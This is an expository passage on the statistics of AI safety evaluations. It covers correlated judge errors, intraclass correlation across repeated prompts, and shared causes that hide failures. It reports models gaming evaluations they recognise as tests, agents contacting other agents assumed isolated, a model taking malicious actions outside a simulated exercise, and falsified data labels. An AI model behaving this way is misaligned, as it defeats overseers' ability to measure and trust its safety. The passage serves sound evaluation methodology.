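Recent system cards still use several units. In its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic gives harmless response rates for single-turn harmful requests and assesses multi-turn behaviour separately. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic observes that the model tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation, a difference that counting single responses could not reveal.

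### When the judge repeats its mistakes

All of these counts depend on correct verdicts. In its guide to best practice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (2026), describes automated evaluations, in which software grades the responses, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI capabilities. The grader, often another language model, applies the failure definition. Kaur points out that a stricter grader, which flags borderline responses, gives a higher failure rate for the same model.

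Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how much the wording of the definition matters. They gave four small commercial models a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one on the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, nearly all in the expected direction. They also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the same meaning. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the judge reread the same text. For three of the four judges, moving the exceptions to a different place in the policy was the most disruptive rewrite.

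Weng and colleagues included many more ambiguous cases than their main source contains, so these percentages are probably higher than a typical evaluation would show. A much larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes when the rewritten policy had the same meaning. Still, Weng and colleagues found a kind of error that repeated verdicts can't reveal. Asking the same judge to read a response three times shows how often its verdicts differ, but the judge reads the same policy each time. If the wording leads it to overlook a certain kind of breach, it will probably do so all three times.

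A judge's mistakes can make verdicts correlated even if the model's behaviour isn't. Suppose a model never breaks the rule, but the judge mistakes any answer that names a toxic chemical for a breach. If each prompt is run ten times and 2% of prompts ask about such chemicals, the judge flags all ten responses to each of those prompts and no others. The verdicts then have a failure rate of 2% and an intraclass correlation of 1. A tester who saw only the verdicts would conclude that 2% of prompts reliably defeat the model's safety training.

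In a success-run test, missed breaches are more dangerous than false alarms. If a judge misses a fifth of the breaches at random, 74 clean verdicts compensate for it, as they did for the factory inspector. Suppose instead that the judge has a one-in-five chance of misreading the policy and missing every breach, and otherwise catches them all. Its average miss rate is the same, but if 5% of responses break the rule, each independently, 74 verdicts will all be clean 22% of the time. More verdicts can't reduce this chance below 20%.

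Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the choice of judge, prompt phrasing or temperature, so they miss the true value more often than they should. Collecting more data makes this worse. If a judge's errors lower a measured failure rate from 5% to 4%, the 95% interval after 400 independent verdicts runs from about 2.1% to 5.9%, which includes the true rate. After 10,000 verdicts, the interval narrows to 3.6% to 4.4% and excludes the true rate.

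Judges also introduce error into comparisons between models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits a score into parts, one of which is how a particular judge responds to a particular system, for instance by preferring its style. Adding judges reduces this part of the error, but adding test items doesn't. If its standard deviation is 2 points, a single judge can reliably detect a difference between two systems only if it is at least about 5.5 points, however many items they answer. With four judges, the minimum is about 2.8 points. If a judge is equally lenient towards both systems, the error cancels out. A success-run test has no second system, so the same leniency directly affects the result.

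Testers can avoid part of the problem by including the judge in the claim. They can claim that this judge, under this written policy, would flag at most 4.95% of responses, which is valid even if the judge is often wrong, as long as the responses are independent. To make a claim about real breaches, testers have to find out how many the judge misses, for example by mixing known breaches into the responses, as ASTM recommends for factory inspectors. If the judge catches all 59 known breaches drawn at random from a varied collection, its miss rate is at most 4.95% at 95% confidence. If it also flags none of 59 responses from the model, the true failure rate is at most 5.2% at 90% confidence. The known breaches need to be independent trials too, because 59 paraphrases of one harmful answer show little more than that the judge recognises that answer. They also need to resemble the breaches the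 model would produce, which is difficult to ensure when it has not yet produced any.

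## How strongly outcomes are correlated in measured data

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike responses to the same prompt are than responses to different prompts. If ρ were 0, 600 responses would count as 600 independent trials whether they came from 600 prompts or 60. Where researchers have repeated the same prompts, ρ is mostly between about 0.25 and 0.9, so it matters whether a tester counts prompts or responses.

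### Why more responses to one prompt soon stop helping

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 150 answers ten times at temperature 0.7, under three versions of the instructions. Human labellers had marked about half of the answers as correct. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation, ρ, separately for the correct and the incorrect answers, so that the difference between good and bad answers would not count as correlation. Across the 21 combinations of model and instructions, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design effect formula, ten verdicts on one answer carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. Treating the ten as independent would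 typically make the standard error 2.8 times too small.

Asking again and again doesn't solve this because, as in Miller's formula, extra responses reduce only the variation among responses to the same prompt. For m responses to one randomly drawn prompt, the variance of the average is

p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

As the number of responses per prompt grows, the variance of their mean falls toward p(1 − p)ρ, the variance that 1/ρ independent responses would give. The effective number of responses per prompt can therefore never exceed 1/ρ.

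For the least correlated of Zhang and Martinez's judges, ρ was 0.503, so its verdicts can be equivalent to at most 1.99 independent ones, however many are collected. Ten verdicts are equivalent to 1.81 independent ones, and twenty would be equivalent to 1.89. When a second, harder set of 100 answers is included, the maximum ranges from 1.04 to 3.13, which corresponds to ρ between about 0.32 and 0.96. These maximums assume that the pattern in ten verdicts would continue with more, which the experiment did not test. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which collected 50 verdicts per question from a language-model judge, also reports that majority votes gain little beyond about 20 verdicts.

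Responses to the same prompt can be correlated even if they come from different models. For *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 120 prompts to each of four commercial models five times. The prompts asked for an estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker in a European city. Software checked whether each answer named a person, and 25.8% did. The intraclass correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Collecting more answers to the same 120 prompts could not raise that number above 465. The models named people at rates from 9.3% to 38.0%, and most pairs of answers to a prompt came from different models, so twenty answers from one model would probably have been more alike.

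Panels of different judges also give correlated verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on the same items at temperature 0. If nine judges are worth two independent votes, as in the title, the average correlation between their errors would be about 0.44.

### One answer per prompt leaves nothing to correlate

One large dataset seems to contradict all this. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to a prompt and choose the better one. For pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee calculated the ordinary standard error and one that allowed for clustering by prompt. The median ratio between them was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. Lee concludes that correlations between votes are negligible in these data.

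The paper's appendix offers a simpler explanation, which is that for any pair of models, more than 99.9% of the prompts received only one vote. With one observation per cluster, the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is, so a ratio of 1.000 is compatible with any correlation. Lee's variance breakdown has the same problem. It attributes a variance of 0.102 to differences between prompts and 0.000 to differences within them, but votes can't vary within a prompt that received only one.

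Lee's data are still a useful example of a design in which ρ doesn't matter. It matters only when a tester tries to get more trials out of fewer prompts.

Lee also calculated what would happen if all the votes formed one cluster. Detecting that people prefer one model 55% of the time takes 1,051 independent votes. With a shared correlation of just 0.0001, it takes 1,174. With 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the effective number of independent votes can't exceed 1/0.001, or 1,000. If every trial in a safety test shared a correlation above about 0.0003, the test could never be equivalent to the 2,995 independent trials needed for a limit of 0.1%. Drawing more prompts would not help, because the correlation would come from something all the prompts share.

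### How harmful responses are spread over prompts

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied unsafe responses directly. They ran all 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, at temperature 0.2. They collected five responses to each prompt, and then 150 more in a separate run. The last column of the table gives the number of failing prompts expected if every prompt had the same failure rate.

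| Model and run | Unsafe responses | Prompts with at least one | Expected if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 5 responses | 7.50% | 771 | about 1,840 |
| Qwen, 150 responses | 7.54% | 1,554 | all 5,694 |
| Gemma, 5 responses | 0.63% | 84 | about 180 |
| Gemma, 150 responses | 0.63% | 290 | about 3,490 |

In Broadwater's earlier papers, the measured failure rate rose as responses accumulated. Here it hardly changed, and only the number of prompts with a known failure rose. Of the prompts that each model had passed five times out of five, 790 of Qwen's 4,923 and 214 of Gemma's 5,610 failed at least once in the longer run. Stored answers can't explain the stable rates, because only 181 of Qwen's 28,470 responses in the short run, and only 11 of Gemma's, were identical to the corresponding ones in the long run.

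Broadwater and Broadwater don't report an intraclass correlation (ρ), but their counts put a lower limit on it. In the short run, Qwen produced about 2,135 unsafe responses, all to the same 771 prompts. It therefore failed on those prompts 55% of the time on average and never failed on the other 4,923. If it had failed equally often on all 771, the least correlated pattern that fits these totals, ρ would be about 0.40 after allowing for chance variation in five responses. Any difference among the 771 makes ρ higher. For Gemma, the same calculation gives at least 0.28.

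If failure rates follow a beta distribution, the counts give more exact estimates of ρ. The short and long runs agree closely for Qwen, at about 0.63 and 0.60, but less closely for Gemma, at 0.48 and 0.37. A beta distribution fitted to Gemma's short run predicts about 210 failing prompts in the long run, but there were 290. Gemma therefore seems to have more prompts that fail only occasionally than the beta distribution allows for, as well as a small group that fail often.

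Failures also cluster among similar prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the short run to rank the prompts that had passed all five times by how likely they were to fail later. Of the 10% of Qwen's prompts ranked most likely to fail, 41% failed in the long run, compared with 16% overall. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. A much simpler ranking, by similarity to prompts that had already failed, worked nearly as well. AIR-BENCH's prompts fall into only 314 groups, each with a single intent, and the researchers never trained on prompts from the group they were ranking. Outcomes on prompts from a list like this are therefore not independent, even if each prompt receives only one response.

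In Larsen's study of refusals, 72% to 82% of the 876 harmful prompts, depending on the model, received the same label (refusal, partial help or compliance) across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed. For those prompts, the 19 later responses added nothing to the first. The study emphasizes the other 18% to 28%, whose label changed at least once. Counting partial help as compliance reduces the average share of prompts whose label changed from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduces it to 11.4%.

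Larsen doesn't report an intraclass correlation either. The judge labelled about 6% of all responses as full compliance. If responses had been independent, about two thirds of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt would have had at least one such response in 20. Only 454 (13%) did. The method used for Qwen and Gemma gives a ρ of at least about 0.4. Trying again therefore works well for an attacker on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest. Among the 454, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

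Most of this compliance was probably with prompts about copyrighted material. Larsen used keywords to sort the prompts by topic and found 112 on this subject, with which models complied 45.9% of the time. At that rate, these prompts alone would produce compliance in 5.9% of all responses, which is almost the whole total. The breakdown is rough, because Larsen doesn't say which models it covers, and it implies more unstable prompts than the paper reports for any single model. If it is even approximately right, a tester who left out these prompts would have seen almost no compliance from the same models.

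### How far the values carry over to rare failures

A success-run test is meant for models that rarely fail, while most of these measurements come from outcomes that were common. For rare failures, ρ has a simple meaning. If one response to a randomly drawn prompt fails, the chance that a second response to the same prompt also fails is

p + ρ(1 − p)

When the failure rate p is small, ρ is roughly the chance that a failure will happen again when someone resends the prompt. It doesn't have to fall as failures become rarer. A model that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others has a ρ of 1, while a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each prompt has the same failure rate but a ρ of 0.

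The best evidence on how ρ changes as failures become rarer is a smaller experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater. They gave Qwen each of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark 25 times with a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, and 25 times without one. Without the system prompt, 485 of the 7,825 responses were unsafe, and they came from 57 requests. With it, 46 were unsafe, and they came from six requests. The table lists this result with the others. "At least" marks lower limits calculated from the published counts.

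| Outcome | Clusters and observations | How often it occurred | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict, Gemma 4 26B (Zhang and Martinez) | 150 answers, 10 verdicts each | about 5% | 0.88 |
| Wrong verdict, Qwen3 1.7B (Zhang and Martinez) | 150 answers, 10 verdicts each | about 22% | 0.50 |
| Answer names a person (Żatuchin) | 120 prompts, 20 answers each | 25.8% | 0.26 |
| Full compliance, four models (Larsen) | 3,504 model and prompt pairs, 20 responses each | about 6% | at least 0.4 |
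| Unsafe response, Qwen on AIR-BENCH (Broadwater and Broadwater) | 5,694 prompts, 5 responses each | 7.5% | at least 0.40 |
| Unsafe response, Gemma on AIR-BENCH (Broadwater and Broadwater) | 5,694 prompts, 5 responses each | 0.63% | at least 0.28 |
| Unsafe response, Qwen on StrongREJECT, no safety prompt | 313 prompts, 25 responses each | 6.2% | at least 0.27 |
| The same, with a safety prompt | 313 prompts, 25 responses each | 0.59% | at least 0.27 |

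The safety prompt cut Qwen's failure rate to about a tenth without changing the lower limit on ρ. It reduced the number of requests that failed from 57 to six, but those six still failed 31% of the time, compared with 34% for the original 57. Failures were therefore still far from independent, even at a rate of about 0.6%. With only six failures to go on, though, a different set of requests could easily have given another result.

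None of these studies measured ρ for failures much rarer than 0.6%. The measurements are enough for a 95/95 claim, which concerns failure rates around 5%, but not for a claim about a 0.1% failure rate. The safety results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and ρ could be higher or lower for larger models with better safety training.

ρ can also vary widely within a single study. Żatuchin's design effects ranged from 2.31 for prompts about Poland to 8.86 for prompts about the Baltic states (ρ of about 0.07 and 0.41), with the same models and method. Responses to the same prompt also agree less as temperature rises, and at temperature 0 with exact arithmetic ρ is 1 by definition.

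These results are strong evidence against assuming that ρ is 0, but they don't give a value that a tester can safely use. Suppose a tester collects ten responses per prompt and wants to make the 95/95 claim. In the worst case, where some prompts fail at one fixed rate and the rest never fail, the tester needs 25 prompts with no failures if ρ is 0.4 and 36 if it is 0.6. If the tester assumes 0.4 but the true value is 0.6, a model that fails 5% of the time could pass the 25-prompt test 12% of the time.

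Even with a correct value of ρ, the limit depends on the method used to calculate it. Kaur describes putting the effective sample size into the success-run formula as a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial instead. For six clean prompts with ten responses each and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10.9 and the heuristic gives a limit of 24.0%, close to the 24.5% from the worst-case pattern. The beta-binomial is the least cautious of the three, with a limit of 16.3%.

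### What a pilot study would need

A tester who wants to use repeated responses therefore needs to estimate ρ in a pilot study that uses the same kind of prompts, the same temperature and the same judge. The pilot must also produce failures. Lee recommends pilots of 30 to 100 votes, which suits Lee's purpose of estimating how strongly people prefer one model. But at a failure rate of 0.6%, 100 responses will contain no failures more than half the time. A tester can get more failures by testing the model without its safety prompt, as Broadwater and Broadwater did with Qwen.

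Because ρ is roughly the chance that a failed prompt fails again, the pilot can estimate it by sending each randomly drawn prompt once and resending only those that failed. If ρ is about 0.4, estimating it to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 92 failing prompts. That requires drawing about 1,230 prompts at a failure rate of 7.5%, or about 14,600 at 0.63%. After 14,600 prompts, the tester has already measured the failure rate far more precisely than a test of 59 prompts could. A pilot on a model that rarely fails is therefore pointless unless the tester will reuse the value of ρ in many later tests.

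The calculation needs only an upper limit on ρ, which takes less work to get. If 30 prompts fail and 12 of them fail again, ρ is at most about 0.57 at 95% confidence. Under the worst-case pattern, the tester can then make the claim after running 34 prompts with ten responses each and seeing no failures. This takes 340 responses instead of 59, and the overall confidence falls to 90% because the limit on ρ could also be wrong.

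The judge can also distort the estimate of ρ, since consistent misreadings raise it and random mistakes lower it. Larsen checked for random mistakes by comparing the judge's labels on pairs of responses with identical text. The labels differed in 0.44% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Broadwater and Broadwater checked for consistent misreadings by having one author score 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The author and the judge agreed on 80%, and the author rated as safe about a fifth of the responses that the judge had flagged. The judge may therefore have regularly misread the responses to some of the failing prompts in their study.

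Without human labels, separating the judge's mistakes from real failures takes more verdicts. Zhang and Martinez proved that when the correlation is unknown, five verdicts per item are enough to estimate the error rates in almost every case, but four are not always enough. In their simulations, the estimates were still too low at high correlations, even with 20 verdicts. Labelling a tenth of the items by hand helped much more, reducing the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.122 to 0.027 in the settings where the judge was better than chance. The way they chose the labelled items probably exaggerates this benefit.

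A pilot must also draw its prompts the same way as the main test. If the main test uses families of prompts, the pilot's precision depends on how many families contain failures, however many prompts each family has. Larsen's 876 prompts may have contained little more than one failing family, the requests for copyrighted text.

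## Whether one shared cause can decide every test outcome

If one family of prompts dominates the results, as requests for copyrighted text may have done in Larsen's data, a tester can draw prompts from more families. That doesn't help if something common to every trial decides the outcome. Suppose a developer tests whether an agent will email confidential files to strangers, and records a failure only when a file arrives. If the simulated email program silently drops every attachment, no trial can fail. The developer will get 59 clean results whether the trials are responses, prompts, whole conversations or even separately trained models. Modelling the dependence between trials doesn't help either, because the correlation is estimated from differences between them, and the faulty email program is the same in all of them.

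In a factory, one shared cause can decide every test result if all the tested parts come from one unusually good lot, or if the inspector measures every part with the same faulty gauge.

### Three causes that every trial can share

Information can pass between runs that the tester believes are separate, for example through a file that one run leaves on a shared disk and later runs read. Responses within one conversation already depend on one another, but a shared file makes whole conversations interdependent. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of fresh runs, but if the first run follows the rule, it leaves a note that makes every later run follow it too. A test of 59 runs in the shared environment would then have no failures 80% of the time, compared with about twice in a million tests if each run had its own environment.

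*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI agents assumed to be isolated had exchanged messages during an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often two models considered this on a similar kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them in 43% of a subsample of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4% and arguably attempted contact in 0.2%. These rates come from one kind of task, and OpenAI says its measurements don't cover agents working for the same user, which it had seen communicating in internal tests.

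The test setting can also differ from real use in the same way on every run. In simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. At those rates, a tester who includes the ban has a 79% chance of seeing no such actions in 59 runs, while a tester who omits it has about a 1 in 1,900 chance. If real users omit the ban, the first tester's clean record is weak evidence of how the model will behave for them.

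Anthropic argued in a paper published in November 2026 that tests with single prompts may not show how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may respond properly at first but give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. A tester could send a million single prompts without creating such a conversation.

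Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave the same way in every test. It could then pass them all and still behave differently in real use. Recognition can also cause failures, because a model that infers that nothing in the test is real may take less care. The Institute noted that Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as simulated, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence about real use.

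### Why confidence stops rising

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is unsafe and that some shared cause hides its failures in every test. As with Salako and Zhao's perfectly correlated system, clean trials can't rule this out, so the assessor's confidence that the model is safe never rises above 95%.

The actual ceiling is usually lower. Suppose the assessor divides the rest of the probability between a model that never fails (75%) and one that fails in 5% of trials with nothing to hide it (20%). After n clean trials, confidence that the model is safe is

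0.75 / (0.75 + 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95^n)

The assessor's confidence in the model is 75% before the test and 92.6% after 59 clean trials, and no number of further clean trials can raise it above 93.75%. The success-run limit is still valid for trials under the test conditions, but the assessor doubts whether those conditions reveal failures at all. An assessor who wants to be 99% confident has to bring the probability of a hidden cause below 1% by some other means.

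Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed the same effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They used estimates from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They supposed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. By their formula, it peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and falls to about 59% with ten. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would hardly ever all pick the same person, so their agreement suggests bias.

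A safety test with no failures can raise the same suspicion when some failures are expected. A judge known to flag 2% of harmless responses by mistake should flag about 20 out of 1,000 harmless responses. If it flags none, the tester should first check whether the judge is working.

### Kaur's argument about a single policy

Kaur applies similar reasoning to a model that recognises tests. She supposes that once the model infers it is being tested, it adopts a single strategic policy, such as refusing everything doubtful, and that this policy produces all its test responses. The model's safety can then affect the responses only through which policy it adopts, so the responses can't reveal more about its safety than the policy itself would.

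Each independent trial normally adds to the total information a tester has. But if a single policy determines all the responses, the total can't exceed the information that policy carries, however many trials the tester runs. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Adding a red-team campaign to a benchmark doesn't raise the limit if the same policy determines the responses to both.

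Suppose that all safe models and 90% of unsafe ones always behave perfectly when tested. An assessor can learn only that the model is one of these, even from a million clean responses, and this multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.9. If the assessor initially thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe, that probability falls only to about 47%. If an unsafe model instead failed independently in 5% of trials, 59 clean results would lower the probability from 50% to about 4.6%.

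Kaur uses this argument to examine where her own limits might fail. Her theorems assume roughly independent trials, and she considers whether adaptive testing could extract more evidence than they allow. With a single policy, the limits seem to become stricter, but she says the argument "is not a proof of tightness by itself". She says the most important open question for her theorems is how well adaptive testing works for rare harms.

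The argument also assumes that the model adopts one policy for the whole test. If the model instead recognises each trial separately with probability 80%, and behaves perfectly when it does, its failure rate in the test is a fifth of its rate elsewhere. More trials still help in this case, but the tester needs 299 clean trials instead of 59 to show a rate below 5% in unrecognised use. By contrast, if there is an 80% chance that the model recognises the whole test and behaves perfectly throughout, it will pass a test of any length at least 80% of the time.

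### How often models notice a test

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones.

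These scores measure what a model can do when asked, but it may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. Evaluators also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be under test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real coding work. The table lists the study's rates beside others.

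| Model | Setting | Share of runs that mention a test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tests for scheming, 2025 | up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over the course of training | 20%, rising to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at equal reasoning effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
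| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| Six models | Test of whether they respect warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% | Infobae |
| The same six | Comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% | Infobae |

Measured rates of test awareness depend heavily on the test, so they don't form a single trend. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months. The counts are lower bounds, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models without written reasoning mention evaluations less than 1% of the time, which doesn't show that they fail to notice. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness into words.

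Noticing a test matters for a success run only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study of ten other models that had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the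 model.

Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, though the tests only approximately matched the real cases. What a model thought the test measured seems to have mattered. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting it, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. That difference doesn't fit a model with one policy for every test. Models sometimes made different guesses about the purpose of the same test. Their guesses could still be correlated, because trials in one environment contain the same clues.

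Anthropic's own results suggest a smaller effect. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also offered another explanation, that noticing a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same process would work in real use too. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that awareness and reasoning about grading appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects".

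Even if the effect is usually modest, it has led evaluators to begin discounting good results. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If those runs were independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.25%. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because rates of awareness were high and testing lasted only three days. OpenAI writes that evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated much like evaluations it saw in training.

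### Which check exposes which cause

Checking the test itself can raise the ceiling on an assessor's confidence, which more clean trials can't do. Suppose the assessor sees a 5% chance of a shared cause, which limits confidence to 95%. If a check with an 80% chance of exposing such a cause finds nothing, that 5% falls to about 1%, and the ceiling rises to about 99%.

| Check | Information passing between runs | A setting unlike real use | Recognition of tests |
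|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh environment for every run | Yes, if results change | No | No |
| Comparison by order and batch | Yes, if some runs share more than others | Only if the setting varies between batches | Only if some batches are easier to recognise |
| Positive control | Only if the information also affects the control | Yes | Only if the control recognises tests as the tested model does |
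| Data from real use | Only if the information passes in real use too | Yes | Yes, if the model doesn't mistake real use for a test |

The simplest way to stop information passing between runs is to give each run a fresh environment, which Kaur requires for any true repeat. Testers still have to check that the environments are separate. They can plant a different harmless code word in each run and search the records of all the other runs for it. Finding even one code word in another run's records shows that information has passed between runs. Finding none is weaker evidence that the runs are separate, because information can pass without the code word.

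To look for dependence on order or batch, the tester runs the trials in random order, records which machine and day each one used, and looks for patterns. If every trial passes, the pass/fail results contain no pattern, so the tester has to compare something else, such as response length or the number of steps the agent took. In a similar check on their own benchmark, Li and colleagues had six models each judge real conversations generated by all six, and found that the generating model accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the judges' scores. Rewriting up to the last nine messages of each conversation didn't remove the effect. They could detect it only because the conversations came from several models. If one model had written them all, the same influence would have been present in every score.

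For a positive control, the tester puts a model known to break the rule through the same test. In the email example, the control would try to send the files, none would arrive, and the tester would discover the fault. If the control breaks the rule even once during the test, the setting can't be hiding every failure, but it may still hide most of them. For example, if the control breaks the rule in 60% of real requests but only 12% of test trials, the test hides 80% of the control's failures. If it hides the same share of the new model's failures, the tester again needs 299 clean trials for a 95/95 claim about real use.

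A control is less useful against test recognition because the model under test may behave differently once it notices the test, as Kaur warned about reference models. Varying the clues, as peralice did by adding a line, is a more direct check. If the failure rate changes, recognition affects the outcome, but an unchanged rate may only mean that the model recognised the test without the line.

Data from real use can expose both an unrealistic test setting and a model that behaves differently under test. A limit calculated from randomly drawn user conversations applies directly to real use, so there is no need to argue that a test resembles it. Real use doesn't entirely stop models from suspecting a test, since Hsu and Arnesen's models mentioned being under test in up to 23.5% of real cases.

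Before release there is no real use to examine, so OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra wrote the last turn of each, and another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). A judge that had to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, while the several models that had done the original work mentioned it in 0.76%. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either Astra or Sol mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, although unvoiced awareness still could.

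РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring of its systems in use and AI agents that search for misbehaviour, and considers the combination more convincing than any one method. By Kaur's argument, the benefit of combining them depends on whether at least one method avoids the shared policy. The agents can show that a failure exists but not how often it happens in real use, and monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. Like a judge, a monitor can repeat its mistakes, so the tester still has to mix known breaches into the logs.
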